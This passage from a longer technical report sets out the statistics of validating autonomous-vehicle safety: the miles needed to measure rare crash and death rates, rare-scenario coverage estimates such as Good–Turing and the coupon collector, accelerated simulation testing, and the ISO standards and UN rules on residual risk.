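Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was 88 metres away, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version also contained other changes, so the result does not show which one made the difference. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had been studying for months. Of the software changes, only the new crossing goal was specific to jaywalking. Keeping the tracking history and braking harder would also help with objects and behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

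## The RAND calculation: how many miles it takes to observe rare events

Uber's rerun of the Tempe recording showed what new software would have done in one crash, but not how often the car would kill somebody in ordinary use. The obvious way to find out is to drive many miles and count the deaths. Two years before the crash, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how many miles this would take. They concluded that no developer could drive that far before putting its cars on sale.

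RAND used human drivers as its benchmark. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and crashes killed 32,719 of them in 2013, or 1.09 people for every 100 million miles. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015 without killing anyone. Human drivers would cause an average of 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of whether Google's cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

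### A test drive without a death

Suppose that a car has a probability F of killing someone in any one mile, and that the miles are independent of each other. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. A clean record is good evidence against a death rate of F if a car with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for n gives

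n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F,

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − F) is very close to −F when F is small. Statisticians know this as the rule of three. After n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, which was larger than any fleet they knew of. Their fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take about 12.5 years to reach n.

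A 95% confidence level means that a car no safer than a human would pass the test of driving 275 million miles without a death at most 5% of the time, not that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safer than a human. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and even a car with one-tenth the human rate would fail about one time in four. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Developers could accept less certainty, and Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses a 50% confidence level for components. That level would still require 64 million miles without a death.

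### Measuring the death rate

Any large fleet will eventually be involved in a death, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars must drive to measure their death rate. The precision depends on the number of deaths. After x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires

x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths.

If the cars are as safe as human drivers, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the 100-car fleet. The expected number of deaths over that distance is 96, so no regulator would approve the test.

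Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would also take centuries. If their death rate is 20% lower, the fleet must drive 5 billion miles (225 years) for an even chance of a statistically significant result, and 11 billion miles (518 years) for an 80% chance. Smaller improvements are harder to detect, so the distance rises to 215 billion miles if the death rate is only 5% lower.

More frequent events take far fewer miles to observe. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths, injuries and crashes, with the time the 100-car fleet would need. All the results use 95% confidence, and the last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

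| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than this, if no event occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate shown to be 20% below the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

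This is why comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers rely on injury and crash rates. These are an imperfect substitute for fatality rates, since a car that avoids most low-speed collisions in city traffic could still handle a rare, deadly scenario badly.

The human benchmark is uncertain. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and it covers all roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, which have a death rate about 20 times higher. A taxi service limited to city streets needs a different benchmark. Strictly speaking, the result also applies only to the software that drove the miles, and no developer will leave its software unchanged for 12.5 years.

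### The same arithmetic for training data

The rule of three also shows how much driving it takes to record a rare scenario for training. If cars meet a scenario on average once in 10 million miles, a fleet must drive about 30 million miles for a 95% chance of recording it at least once, and a billion miles for an expected 100 examples. The 100-car fleet would need about 16 months to drive 30 million miles and 46 years to drive a billion. If there were 10,000 kinds of scenario this rare, about 500 would still be missing from the data after 30 million miles.

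The mileage figures show how long it takes to collect examples of rare events, but not how many examples a model needs. People, for instance, typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, which at 30 mph is under 3,000 miles, without seeing most of the emergencies they will later have to handle.

The calculation also assumes that the fleet drives where the scenario occurs. Suppose the scenario happens only on snowy roads, which account for 2% of all miles driven. It would then occur once in 200,000 miles on those roads, so 600,000 miles of driving on snow would give a 95% chance of recording it. A fleet in a city without snow would never record it, however far it drove.

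For the same reason, miles on familiar roads add little. On their last few thousand trips along the Tempe route, Uber's cars could still encounter unusual behaviour by other road users, but no new junctions or road markings and hardly any new weather.

### Tesla's 10 billion miles

A fleet of 100 cars now looks small. Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over if necessary. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that safe driving without supervision would take "roughly 10 billion miles of training data", because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". According to Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk*, he was replying to a post by Paul Beisel, formerly of Apple and Rivian, about the gap between demonstrations and finished products. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla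 Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) interprets the remark as aimed mainly at the chip company NVIDIA, which had just announced its own driving plans.

Musk's figure is close to RAND's 8.8 and 11 billion miles, but this looks like a coincidence. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it takes to measure a death rate, while Musk was estimating how many it takes to train a system. His post did not explain how he reached the number. Ten billion miles would contain about 1,000 examples of a scenario that occurs once in 10 million miles, but only about 10 of one that occurs once in a billion.

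Tesla passed the mark a few months later. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) cites the total from the company's safety page and reports that by late April the fleet was driving about 29 million miles a day with FSD, double the rate at the start of the year. If it has kept up that pace, the total would be over 14 billion by October 2026. Carscoops reports that the safety page showed 10.03 billion miles, more than 3.7 billion of them in cities, and notes that unsupervised driving still did not appear close. Tesla had already missed its target of delivering it by the end of 2025.

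This is weak evidence against Musk's claim, since he called the figure rough and a company needs time to train on new data. But it does suggest that mileage is a poor guide to when a system will be ready. Most Tesla owners presumably drive the same few routes every week, so the 10 billionth mile was probably much less informative than the first.

At 29 million miles a day, Tesla's fleet covers RAND's 275 million miles in less than ten days and the 11 billion in just over a year. But a human was supervising, so these miles measure how safe the system and its driver are together and can't settle RAND's question. There would have been more crashes without the driver, and the mileage doesn't show how many more.

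Driverless robotaxis, such as Waymo's, produce the right kind of miles, but there are far fewer of them than Teslas. A company with 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would take about 20 months to reach 275 million miles, which is practical, but nearly 70 years to reach 11 billion.

### The curse of rarity

Even if a fleet records a rare scenario, a model may learn little from it. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that the information in a few dangerous moments is hard to extract from a huge amount of normal driving data. They attribute this to the extreme rarity of dangerous events and the enormous number of variables that can contribute to them. People in the industry usually blame the long tail, but Liu and Feng do not consider the shape of the distribution essential.

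A training program usually averages the parameter changes from a batch of examples before applying them. If one example in a million is dangerous and a batch contains 1,000 examples, then 999 batches out of 1,000 contain no dangerous example. In the remaining batch, the dangerous example counts for a thousandth of the average, and random variation among the others can easily outweigh its effect.

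Liu and Feng state this as a theorem. Let ρ be the share of examples that are dangerous, and suppose the changes calculated from ordinary examples average to zero. Ignoring the ordinary examples then leaves the expected change the same. If the size of the changes is also unrelated to whether an example is dangerous, the variance with all the examples is at least 1/ρ times the variance with the dangerous ones alone. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large.

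Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth, which sounds worse than it is because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. Under their theorem, when events become ten times rarer, the variance becomes about ten times larger. The assumptions also limit where the theorem applies. Ordinary driving teaches a car to stay in its lane, so the theorem applies best to skills needed only in emergencies. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold mainly at the start of training, when the parameters are still random.

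One remedy is to train only on the dangerous examples, but developers have to find them first. In an earlier preprint of the same title, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that training requires near misses, in which the car did something right, as well as crashes. Much of a recording that ends in a crash may be uneventful. The search also gets harder as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

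### Testing without the uneventful moments

Simulation can avoid some of this problem, because developers can make dangerous events happen more often and then correct for the increased frequency. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues apply this idea to measuring a car's crash rate. They use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error with a numerical reward, to control the traffic around the car under test. The car's own software stays the same.

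The researchers started with a simulation of normal traffic. They used recordings of real drivers in Michigan to estimate how likely a driver is to brake, accelerate or change lanes in a given situation, and every simulated driver chose manoeuvres with those probabilities. In this traffic, the car under test crashed about once in 6 million trips of 400 metres. They then trained a neural network to determine when, and with what probability, one of the other drivers should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The rest of the traffic kept driving normally.

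This network is hard to train because almost nothing that happens in normal traffic affects whether there is a crash, a problem known as the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments when nothing the other drivers do would noticeably change the risk of a crash. They joined the remaining, critical moments together, so that the reward for a crash passes directly from each one to the one before it. In one simulated crash, a driver cuts in and makes the car under test brake, and a second driver moves over from behind 2.8 seconds later. Training skips the 28 time steps in between.

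They compared dense reinforcement learning with the ordinary kind on a simpler task, in which the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and was trained to make the car crash. The dense version, which discarded 99.3% of the time steps, learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary version used all of them and made no progress.

A car tested in such traffic crashes far more often than it would on a real road, so the researchers give each crash a weight. If x is everything the other drivers do during a test, P(x) is its probability in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic, then

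crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where n is the number of tests and c(xᵢ) is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. Suppose that real drivers would cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, and that the network makes a simulated driver do it once in 100 times. A crash that follows counts as a hundredth of a crash. If more than one manoeuvre has an altered probability, the program multiplies the ratios. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, as long as the altered traffic can produce every sequence of events that leads to a crash in normal traffic.

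In the altered traffic, the car crashed in 0.32% of tests, about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 in the altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. In the other motorway simulations, the altered traffic required about 940 to 2,300 times fewer tests, with the smallest reduction for the longest trips.

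The largest reduction in testing, by a factor of about 100,000, came when a real Lincoln drove among simulated vehicles on two test tracks in Michigan. The evaluation took only 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. The researchers had simplified their models of the other drivers for these tests because even the accelerated method would otherwise have taken more laps than a university group could manage. The Lincoln also received the simulated vehicles' positions by radio and did not have to recognise anything, so these tests could not have revealed a classification failure like the one in Tempe.

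"Unbiased" here means that the estimate matches the simulation of normal traffic, even if that simulation doesn't match the road. If the driver models make dangerous cutting-in ten times too rare, the resulting crashes get a tenth of the weight they should. If the models never produce a behaviour, P(x) is zero and the weighting cannot correct for the omission. The recordings behind the models contain few examples of very rare behaviour, so the curse of rarity affects the models too. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulations can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. The study also covered only vehicles on roads of different shapes, though Feng and colleagues think they could add weather and other conditions given enough data.

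The method is still very useful for comparing two versions of a car's software in ordinary traffic, a comparison that would otherwise take millions of tests. It reduces the number of tests needed to measure the effect of known behaviour, but it can't discover behaviour missing from the driver models.

### The cost of waiting

Kalra, who helped produce RAND's mileage figures, argued against waiting too long for proof of safety before allowing driverless cars on the road. With her colleague David Groves, she built a model of road deaths over several decades and ran it for 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises the results and describes two of these futures in detail.

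In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. In the other scenario, regulators insist on near-perfection, so the cars go on sale only in 2040, but buyers trust them more and they reach 80% of miles in 30 years. By 2070, the early release has saved 1.1 million lives and the late release 580,000.

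Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the long term in all 500 futures, and in the short term in most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early introduction could save thousands more lives than waiting in the first 15 years and hundreds of thousands more over 30.

The model assumes that the cars improve with experience, and that they gain it faster when more people use them. This is reasonable, although it ignores the difference between new miles and repeated ones. That omission may not affect the result much. The cars become nearly perfect in 2035 in one scenario and by 2040 in the other, so most of the lives saved must come from having somewhat safer cars on the road 20 years earlier.

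Kalra and Groves also acknowledge a political risk. A crash could cause such a backlash that the industry comes to a halt, which might cost more lives than a delay, and Kalra's own view was that the best time to introduce the cars is probably somewhere between the two extremes. (RAND discloses that her husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a company that develops driverless vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the work.)

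The most important assumption is that the cars really are 10% safer when they go on sale. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the 100-car fleet would have to drive about 51 billion miles, which would take over 2,300 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 10% improvement in the death rate. Kalra and Groves accept that there is no agreed way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. A regulator who adopted their policy would have to rely on injury rates, simulations and tests of selected scenarios, and could unknowingly approve a car that was 10% worse than a human driver.

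## ISO 21448: estimating the risk from scenarios nobody has listed

A developer who can't drive far enough to measure a death rate still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from scenarios nobody has thought to test. The main standard on this problem for cars is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which is meant for systems ranging from emergency braking to fully driverless cars (ISO, 2022).

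### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448 covers the harm a car can do while every component works as designed, for instance when its software misinterprets an image from a working camera. ISO notes that this is particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning. The older standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error, and assumes that a car is safe as long as it does what its engineers specified.

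The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It may be an insufficiency of specification, where the engineers' description of what the car must do is wrong or incomplete, or a performance insufficiency, such as the limited range of a sensor. ISO's example of the first is a specification that leaves out an uncommon road sign. Either type does harm only when a scenario contains a triggering condition, which sets off the wrong reaction. In another of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

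The Tempe crash did not require a broken part, and it fits this scheme quite well, although ISO published the standard four years later and wrote it for production cars, not test cars. Uber's failure to design for jaywalkers was an insufficiency of specification. The software kept reclassifying Herzberg, which was a performance insufficiency, and her crossing away from a crosswalk triggered both. The operator was watching a television show, which would count as indirect misuse, ISO's term for behaviour that doesn't cause the system's mistake but makes it harder to correct.

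### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about a scenario and whether the car behaves hazardously in it. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A cyclist in daylight, whom the car passes safely in tests | Low sun that hides a traffic light from the camera, found in tests and not yet fixed |
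| **Unknown** | A strange vehicle that the car happens to avoid | A strange vehicle that the car hits |

Development should leave as little as possible in the right-hand column. Testers look for unknown hazardous scenarios, and once they find one, engineers can change the software or restrict the operational design domain (ODD) so that the scenario no longer leads to harm. Clause 10 deals with known scenarios. Under clause 11, developers evaluate the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios and document the result.

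Developers can't estimate the risk from unlisted scenarios one scenario at a time. ISO 21448's definitions suggest using two quantities instead. An acceptance criterion is a limit on risk, such as one accident per X kilometres, which developers might derive from traffic statistics. A validation target is a test result that supports the claim that the car meets this limit, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours. A long run on public roads includes unlisted scenarios about as often as they normally occur, so developers don't need to name them in advance.

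By the 3/n rule, showing that a car causes no more than one hazardous event per 100,000 hours requires about 300,000 hours without one, or 34 years of continuous driving for a single car. ISO 21448 does not set the acceptable rate. It defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts", so someone else has to choose the rate.

### Searching for gaps in scenarios and data

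Developers can also look for unknown scenarios deliberately. ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), describes how to do this for limited-access highways, the only roads it covers. Developers define the range of relevant scenarios, identify factors that make harm more likely or more severe, and choose test scenarios that represent the range well enough. Annex K describes constrained random testing, in which a program picks values such as speeds and distances at random within set limits and testers look for combinations the car handles badly. Annex L is about whether developers have enough traffic data to set those limits. Both annexes are informative, so developers can comply with the standard without following them.

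ISO suggests starting from known hazardous scenarios and varying their properties. This can reveal unexpected combinations of familiar features, such as a car cutting in at an awkward speed just as the car ahead brakes. It will not introduce an object that nobody has included in the program, such as a sofa falling off a lorry. The method also leaves out most weaknesses of the individual system, such as a machine learning model's tendency to misclassify objects, which are left to other kinds of analysis. Uber's classification failure would therefore have been outside its main focus.

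ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers who claim to follow it must analyse their data sets for shortcomings that could make the system violate a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures. If a model meets its requirements for only some of the inputs it may receive, they must report this to the people responsible for the larger system. What counts as enough data depends on the system's safety requirements.

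Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for the British standards body BSI, in which a model has to detect stop signs. He lists six features that could make a sign hard to see: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. Each has three or four levels, which gives

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations, and the data must represent every combination that can occur. The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. One image of every class in every combination would already come to 74,304, so even this short list is more than the data could cover in full, unless many of the combinations are impossible. Hawkins looks at how the features are distributed, finds too few images with heavy rain, and fills the gap with synthetic ones.

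Hawkins's list, simplified for the example, has no entry for snow, so the check could not reveal a lack of snowy images. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues survey the wider field in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2024) and conclude that current methods can't deal with the difficulties inherent in AI systems. They don't expect formal proofs of safety for such complex models and argue that any assurance has to be based on data.

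### The Good–Turing estimate

Data can tell developers something about what they are missing. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking German codes, and Good published the solution in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next scenario is of a kind not yet seen in the data. If n is the number of observations and N₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

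missing mass ≈ N₁ / n.

If we remove one observation at random from the collection, its kind is absent from the rest only if it was the sole example, which has probability N₁/n. This is therefore how often an observation is new when the other n − 1 are already known. In a large collection, one more observation makes little difference, so N₁/n also estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. The estimate needs no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

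Suppose a fleet records 100,000 encounters with other road users and obstacles and sorts them into kinds, 120 of which occur exactly once. The missing mass is then about 120/100,000, or 0.12%, so the fleet should expect about one encounter in 833 to be of a new kind.

The random error is fairly small. A common approximation of the standard error is √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If there are 40 of those, the standard error is about 14 in 100,000, and the 95% range is 0.09% to 0.15%.

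If the fleet's data are also the training data, coverage is one minus the missing mass, or 99.88% here. Missing mass differs slightly from ISO's "unknown" because it includes scenarios that developers know about but have never recorded. For example, they may have tested a horse-drawn carriage in simulation even though none of their cars has encountered one.

### From new scenarios to injuries

The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of the missing scenarios, which is part of what the risk formula lacked. Calculating the risk also requires knowing how often, on average, the car mishandles a new kind of scenario and how often that injures someone.

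Suppose that the invented fleet has one encounter per mile, that its cars mishandle 10% of new kinds, and that 1% of those mistakes cause an injury. In a million miles, the cars would have

1,000,000 × 0.0012 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 1.2

injuries from new kinds of scenario. Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers works out at 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. A car like this would cause more injuries in unfamiliar scenarios alone than an average human driver does in all scenarios together, even though its data cover 99.88% of what it meets.

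The three factors are not equally well known. Suppose the developers have watched the car in 30 scenarios of new kinds, and it mishandled three of them without hurting anyone. The table shows the values consistent with these observations at 95% confidence. Each row varies one factor and keeps the others fixed.

| Factor | Value used | Consistent with the data | Injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
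| Missing mass | 0.12% | 0.09% to 0.15% | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| New kinds mishandled | 10% | 2% to 27% | 0.3 to 3.2 |
| Mistakes that injure someone | 1% | 0% to 63% | 0 to 76 |

The share of mistakes that injure someone is by far the largest source of uncertainty, because three mistakes give almost no information about it. The developers know the missing mass best of the three quantities, even though it concerns scenarios nobody has listed.

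More driving would narrow the last range only slowly. To show that at most 1% of mistakes cause an injury, the developers would have to observe about 300 mistakes with no injuries. At the invented rates, that would take 3,000 encounters with new kinds and at least 2.5 million miles, probably far more, because new kinds become rarer as the collection grows. If a safety driver intervenes, nobody finds out whether the mistake would have hurt someone. Developers therefore have to rely heavily on simulation and judgement.

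### How long it takes to collect every kind

The Good–Turing estimate doesn't say when a collection will be complete. If developers start with a fixed list of kinds, they can use a classic result called the coupon collector's problem. A collector buys packets that each contain one of N different coupons, all equally likely. The average number of packets needed for a full set is

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

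Collecting all 1,000 coupons takes about 7,485 packets on average. The first 500 different coupons take only about 693 of those, while the last coupon alone takes about 1,000. A 95% chance of completing the set requires nearly 9,900 packets.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) apply the coupon collector's problem to driving in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*. They treat types of scenario as coupons and recorded scenarios as packets, to give a statistical guarantee that the recordings contain every type. Testers can then use statistics to decide when to stop collecting data, rather than relying on their impression of how complete it is.

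Real scenarios are far from equally likely, so encountering every kind takes much longer. If one kind occurs once in 10 million miles, encountering all 1,000 takes at least 10 million miles on average, however common the other 999 are. The calculation also requires an estimate of how many kinds exist and how rare the rarest is. Developers can look up the number of official traffic signs, but not the number of different things that might happen on a public road.

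### Why fixing surprises may not reduce them

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that a car may never become safe enough if its developers deal with unlisted scenarios by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it, and driving on. Whether this process works depends on how the surprises are distributed.

On each of two hypothetical roads, a car meets a surprise once every 1,000 miles on average. The first road has only 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring about once every 10,000 miles. After 100,000 miles, the developers will almost certainly have met and fixed all of them. The second road has a million kinds, each occurring about once every billion miles. After 100,000 miles, the developers will have met about 100 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. Fixing every one leaves about 999,900 kinds and reduces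 the rate of surprises by only 0.01%. Halving the rate this way would take about 693 million miles of driving.

The Good–Turing estimate differs between these two roads. On the first, every kind turns up about 10 times and hardly any exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is close to zero. On the second, about 100 kinds turn up once in 100,000 miles, so the estimate is one new kind every 1,000 miles, which is correct. Developers can therefore check whether they are in Koopman's situation by tracking how N₁/n changes as the data grow. Real roads are presumably somewhere in between. For example, if the frequency of the k-th most common kind is proportional to 1/k², the missing mass is inversely proportional to the square root of the mileage, so 100 times as much driving makes new kinds 10 times rarer.

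The argument is weaker if one fix covers many kinds of surprise. A model that has learned to avoid a fallen sofa, for example, may well avoid a fallen mattress too. Suppose that the million kinds on the second road fall into 1,000 groups, and that a fix for one kind works for its whole group. Each group then turns up once in a million miles, and halving the rate takes about 693,000 miles instead of 693 million. Koopman's pessimism depends mainly on how far fixes generalise, which his argument doesn't settle. He concluded that cars must be robust to novelty and must also detect when they meet something unexpected.

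### Measuring coverage on real driving data

*Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (2019), by Erwin de Gelder of the Dutch organisation TNO and colleagues, describes a way to measure how complete a set of real driving data is. The researchers divide driving into activities such as braking or changing lanes, and describe each one by a few numbers. They then estimate how these numbers are distributed and how much error remains in the estimate. When more data would barely improve the estimate, the data set is nearly complete for that activity. The method gave correct answers on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true distribution, and they then applied it to a small set of real recordings. Developers can use it to check whether their data cover the full range of ordinary braking, but it can't detect an activity that nobody has defined.

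A later study, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* by de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), describes metrics for whether a collection of scenarios covers all relevant aspects of the ODD and whether it covers everything relevant in the recordings it came from. The researchers extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Coverage reached 100% under certain conditions. Where it didn't, the metrics showed which data or scenarios would raise it.

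That 100% is a share of the aspects the researchers chose to check, in recordings of a few short stretches of motorway in good weather. The measure can identify which of those aspects are missing from the data, but it isn't comparable with the 99.88% in the Good–Turing example, which estimates how much of future driving the data represent. The researchers left the completeness of the driving data for future work.

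### What the estimates assume

All these methods require someone to decide when two scenarios are of the same kind, and the result depends heavily on that decision. If the invented fleet sorts its 100,000 encounters into "vehicle", "person", "animal" and "other", no kind occurs only once and the estimated missing mass is zero. If it also distinguishes the same encounters by exact speed, distance and colour, each one is unique and the estimate is 100%. Hawkins made such a decision when he merged warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, which were rare in the data, into one class. This balanced the data set without adding any images.

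For safety, two scenarios should count as the same kind if the car handles both equally well. But developers can only learn this by testing, and the answer can change with the next software version. It is more practical to calculate the estimate for several groupings and report the whole range. An estimate that stays near 0.1% across all reasonable groupings deserves much more trust than one that rises to 5% when developers split "animal" into species.

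In May 2026, an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed that draft United Nations rules on automated driving include animals in the definition of "other road user", according to the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some of the experts drafting the rules asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter to a later meeting.

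The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that observations are independent. Suppose three cars from the same fleet had driven past each of the 120 rare scenarios. No kind of scenario would then have occurred exactly once, and the estimate would drop from 0.12% to zero, although the fleet had learned nothing more about the scenarios it hadn't seen. Test fleets are prone to such repeats because they often drive the same streets at the same times. Developers can reduce the problem by counting separate occasions, so that a carnival procession recorded by 50 cars counts as one observation. This leaves fewer observations and makes the estimate less precise.

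Finally, the next scenario has to come from the same environment as the previous ones. An estimate from one city applies only to that city, and only until the environment changes. Shared electric scooters spread through many cities within a year or two, and nobody could have predicted them from driving data collected before they arrived. A simple check is to set aside the most recent month of driving and measure what share of its encounters are of kinds absent from the earlier data. If the estimate from the earlier data was 0.12% and the actual share is 0.5%, the roads have changed or the observations were less independent than they seemed. The check can't be used to predict future changes, but it shows how wrong such estimates have been in the past.

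### How regulators accept what is left

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum on vehicle regulations, voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems, both with the same content. The rules do not require manufacturers to prove that a car can handle everything. They belong to two international agreements with different members, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this. According to a Federal Register notice, each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the rules.

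The regulation under the 1958 agreement, No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notification of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted and take effect on the same day, at the end of January 2027.

According to UNECE, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is safe enough to sell. The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft, that the argument must show a residual risk below the level of "unreasonable risk", and that the rules set no single performance threshold.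 UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the benchmark as a competent human driver.

This flexibility is sensible because so little can be proved about unlisted scenarios, and a fixed test would encourage manufacturers to prepare for the test. But it leaves much of the decision to the authority that assesses the safety case. Two manufacturers could sort the same scenarios differently and report very different coverage, each with a reasonable argument, and the authority would need to know enough statistics to notice that the sorting caused the difference. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which is meant to help authorities judge such evidence consistently, was still a draft when the forum voted. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that at least two rounds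 of amendments to the rules are planned, with final drafts due by January 2029.

Manufacturers must also monitor their cars after approval and report what they find. Sidley notes that these findings feed back into the hazard analysis, so an unlisted scenario can become a known one. Monitoring is an effective check on injuries. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis might cover 450,000 miles a day. At the hypothetical rate of 1.2 injuries per million miles, someone would be hurt about every two days, and the manufacturer would notice within weeks.

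Monitoring can't give such a quick answer about deaths because they are far rarer. It also finds an unknown scenario only after a car has met it on a public road, as Waymo's recalls illustrate. The people nearby have not agreed to take part in the search.

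## Adding rare scenarios to training data: fleet miles, selected clips and synthetic scenes

Once developers know that a car mishandles a scenario, they can add examples of it to the training data by recording more driving, selecting clips from existing recordings, or generating synthetic scenes. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how well these methods work, though only a few of the experiments test rare scenarios separately.

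### More driving

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on 447,000 hours of Waymo driving, about 5.6 million miles, all with human safety drivers at the wheel. The models received five seconds of data on road users' positions and speeds, the road layout and the traffic lights, rather than camera images, and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. Each doubling of the computation used in training reduced the loss by about the same percentage (a power law). More computation also improved the models' driving in simulation.

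Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, varied the amount of data directly. Their models, trained at NVIDIA, planned a path from camera images. The smallest training set contained 16 hours of driving and the largest 8,192, and each was twice the size of the one before. Researchers often describe this kind of scaling with the formula

error ≈ β · x^c,

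where x is the amount of training data, and β and c are constants that depend on the problem. The exponent c is negative, so the error falls as x grows. If c were −0.2, for example, halving the error would take 32 times as much data, and a developer with 8,192 hours would need about 262,000.

It's less clear whether rare scenarios benefit equally. Naumann and colleagues report separate results for lane keeping (91.8% of the data), turns (5.2%) and lane changes (3%). With plenty of data, the larger of their two networks improved faster than the smaller one on all three. But even lane changes are common, and the largest training set includes roughly 250 hours of them. A scenario that comes up once in 10,000 hours has a 44% chance of being absent from that set. The researchers also kept the mix of roads, weather and light the same at every training set size, and did not examine which recordings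 were most informative.

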